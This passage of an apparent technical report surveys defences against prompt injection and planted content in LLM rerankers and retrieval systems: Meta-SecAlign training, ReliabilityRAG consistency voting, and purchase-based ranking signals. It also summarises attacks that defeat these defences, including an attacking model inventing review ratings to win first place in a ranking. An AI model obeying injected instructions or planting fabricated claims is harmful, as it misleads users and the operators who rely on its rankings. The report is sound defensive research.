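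StruQ, a method from 2024, also changes the model. The application puts the trusted request and the untrusted data in separate slots, and the software that builds the input stops text in the data slot from creating a trusted slot. For a reranker, the ranking instructions and the query would go in the trusted slot and the candidates in the data slot. The model needs training to follow instructions only from the trusted slot.

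*SecAlign* (2024) provides such training by showing the model a good and a bad answer to the same input. In an example from Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, the request is for a recipe and the data contains the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The good answer is an omelette recipe, and the bad answer explains the origins of yoga. Training minimises

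loss = −log σ( β × [ log( p(good) / p₀(good) ) − log( p(bad) / p₀(bad) ) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model now gives an answer, p₀ is that probability before training, β is a constant, and σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^−x). At the start, p equals p₀ and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely and the bad one less likely, relative to the original model.

Chen and colleagues found that SecAlign cut Llama-3.3-70B's success rate on AgentDojo tasks without attacks from 59.8 to 6.2 percent. SecAlign's training examples always had the injected instruction at the end, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the beginning. It also uses the original model's answers as the good and bad examples, so that training doesn't teach the model another model's style. Llama-3.3-70B's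 success rate rose to 84.5 percent, but other models showed no such gain over their original versions.

The next table shows how often injected instructions succeeded, in percent. AlpacaFarm and SEP test ordinary text tasks, and AgentDojo tests agents.

| Test | Llama-3.3-70B | With Meta-SecAlign | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 95.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| SEP | 99.7 | 4.0 | 52.6 | 74.6 |
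| AgentDojo | 14.7 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 2.3 |

The two commercial models resisted commands well as agents but often obeyed them in SEP. Reranking is probably closer to SEP, because the model only has to process some text and write an answer. A model with good security scores as an agent may therefore not be a safe reranker.

The training doesn't seem to make models worse at handling legitimate text that contains instructions, such as a product manual. When Chen and colleagues asked for paraphrases of such sentences, the trained model gave a correct one 78.9 percent of the time, compared with 19.8 percent for the original model.

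Meta-SecAlign adds no computation when the model is in use, but it requires access to the model's weights. It also relies on the application labelling trusted and untrusted text correctly. If a developer puts the candidates in the same slot as the ranking instructions, as is common in reranking prompts, the model can't use the distinction it has learned.

Adaptive attackers can overcome the training too. An attack that used the model's internal calculations succeeded in 47.1 percent of attempts against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign. Nasr and colleagues reached 96 percent with their rewriting program, and another of their attacks beat StruQ in every case they tried, often by imitating the system's own instructions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't solve prompt injection. They point to newer work, including SecPO, which trains models against adversarial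 attacks, and SecOPD, part of an effort to secure reasoning models.

None of these tests used a ranking task. Even if the training works perfectly, it should make little difference against the persuasion attacker, because a false claim that the storage box holds 24 ounces of water isn't an instruction for the model to ignore.

### Combining answers from separate documents

When several documents answer the same question, a system can read each one separately and look for agreement among the answers. RobustRAG does this by majority vote, using either keywords from the separate answers or the probabilities of the next word. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) point out in *ReliabilityRAG* that this loses much of the information in the documents. Their method instead chooses a group of documents that are consistent with each other, and the generator reads that group in full.

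ReliabilityRAG has a language model answer the question from each document alone. A smaller model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and a program finds the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two groups are equally large, the program picks the one with higher-ranked documents.

In the earlier example about whether goldfish keep growing, if documents 1, 2 and 4 answer yes and documents 3 and 5 answer no, the generator receives 1, 2 and 4. Without document 4, each answer would have two documents, and the generator would receive 1 and 2 because they rank higher.

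Shen and colleagues used ten documents per question and put an injected instruction in the first or last one. These results are for GPT-4o-mini. The NQ figures are percent accuracy, and the figures for written biographies are scores out of 100 given by another model.

| Method | NQ, no attack | NQ, first attacked | NQ, last attacked | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, first attacked | Biographies, last attacked |
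|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG barely lowers answer quality when there is no attack, whereas RobustRAG lowers it noticeably, especially for long answers. Shen and colleagues report similar trends when the planted document contains false statements instead of a command, so ReliabilityRAG also offers some protection against the persuasion attacker. It requires extra computation, since ten documents take ten separate answers and 45 contradiction checks before the final answer.

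Shen and colleagues also prove that if at most a fifth of the documents are planted and the contradiction checker makes few enough errors, the chance of choosing a planted document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. With a perfect checker, it is enough that fewer than half of the documents are planted. An attacker who can publish many pages may exceed either threshold, so limiting the number of documents from one owner would help this method too.

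For longer lists, ReliabilityRAG draws 20 random groups of two documents and combines their answers. Each document is 10 percent less likely to be drawn than the one above it. With 50 documents, the first has about a 99 percent chance of appearing in at least one group, and the last has about a 2 percent chance. The last document therefore rarely reaches the model, which largely explains why an attack on it left GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on NQ at 68.6 percent, the same as without an attack.

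The method therefore relies heavily on planted documents ranking low. Shen and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing to web search engines' long experience of fighting manipulation. The assumption is much weaker if the ranking comes from an LLM reranker that judges only text, because a document that fooled the reranker would also count as one of the most reliable. It's safer to take the reliability order from evidence that the reranker didn't produce.

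Agreement is also a poor test for product listings. Ten listings for water bottles may each lead the model to recommend a different bottle. If the checker treats all ten answers as contradicting one another, the largest consistent group contains one document, and the tie-breaking rule picks the top-ranked listing. The approach suits independent product reviews better than sellers' descriptions.

*SilentRetrieval* tested combined defences against fluent planted passages that contained false claims. Together, reranking, combined keyword and vector search, and separate reading of passages reduced the attack's success rate from 57.5 to 25.6 percent, but multiplied the delay by six. The strongest combination reduced the rate to 21.3 percent, so about one question in five still got the attacker's answer.

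### Signals that an author can't easily forge

An operator can also use evidence from outside the document to rank it. For shopping, Yin and colleagues point to ratings, reviews, brand reputation and past sales, which a seller can't easily forge.

One of Caville and colleagues' attacks shows how useful a shop's own records could be. Vague praise failed to get a tour operator to the top of Sonnet's list. The attacking model then imitated the evidence on competitors' pages and invented a first-place ranking on a review platform, with a 4.9 rating from 1,057 reviews. When Sonnet ranked the operator second, it still described this as the operator's own claim. When it ranked the operator first, it stated the claim as fact. A system with access to the platform's data could have checked the numbers without judging the writing.

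Caville and colleagues suggest giving less weight to a ranking claim that no independent source supports, but they didn't test this. These studies also don't measure how much purchase or rating data would reduce attacks on a reranker. The main arguments for using such signals are that they are hard to forge and that, in an experiment by Yao and colleagues, choosing pages by the authority of the source gave more accurate answers.

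Suppose a shop multiplies each relevance score by an estimate of how often buyers keep the product:

estimated keep rate = (18 + purchases kept) / (20 + total purchases)

A new listing starts with an estimated keep rate of 18/20, or 0.9, the shop's average. The storage box's persuasive text gives it a relevance score of 0.95, so its total starts at 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. An established bottle with a relevance score of 0.80 and a keep rate of 0.95 has a total of 0.76. If only 60 percent of buyers keep the box, its estimated keep rate falls to 0.8 after ten purchases and its total falls to 0.76. The next few purchases put it below the bottle.

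So the shop corrects the ranking only after some shoppers have bought the wrong product. The seller could also open a new account and start again at 0.9. Starting new listings at a lower rate would make this less rewarding, but it would also hold back honest newcomers. The signal doesn't catch false claims that buyers never notice, such as an invented statement about recycled material. A seller can also buy fake purchases and reviews, which is worthwhile if a high rank brings in more than they cost.

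### What is left for each kind of collection

For a closed collection, such as a staff handbook, the operator should focus mostly on controlling who can add or edit documents. It also needs to identify content that enters without approval, such as incoming email, support tickets and imported files, and index it separately or label its source. With sensible access rules, the operator is fairly free to choose the best reranker, including a general chat model. Some risk remains from stolen accounts, dishonest employees and approved documents that are out of date.

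A semi-open collection, such as a shop or job site, has many writers with something to gain, but the operator knows who they are and has its own records about them. A small scoring model that reads one listing at a time is a sensible default. The operator can strip hidden text, block obvious commands automatically and send doubtful cases to a person. It should check important claims against its records, delay the effect of repeated edits and let purchases or verified references affect the final order. New sellers and claims that are hard to check will still be a problem.

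When anyone can add documents to a collection, the builder usually can't punish people who abuse it. Links, clicks and the publisher's history become more important, and the builder of a system without such data may do better to buy results from a search engine that has it. For factual questions, the builder can compare answers from independently owned sites and include any disagreement in the generated answer. This takes several times as much computation, so it makes most sense where a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

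If only interested parties write about a product or person, the system may have no independent pages to compare. It can then attribute the claim to its source or decline to recommend anything. A planted page may still reach the generator, so if the generator can send messages or spend money, the builder should require the user's approval for those actions.
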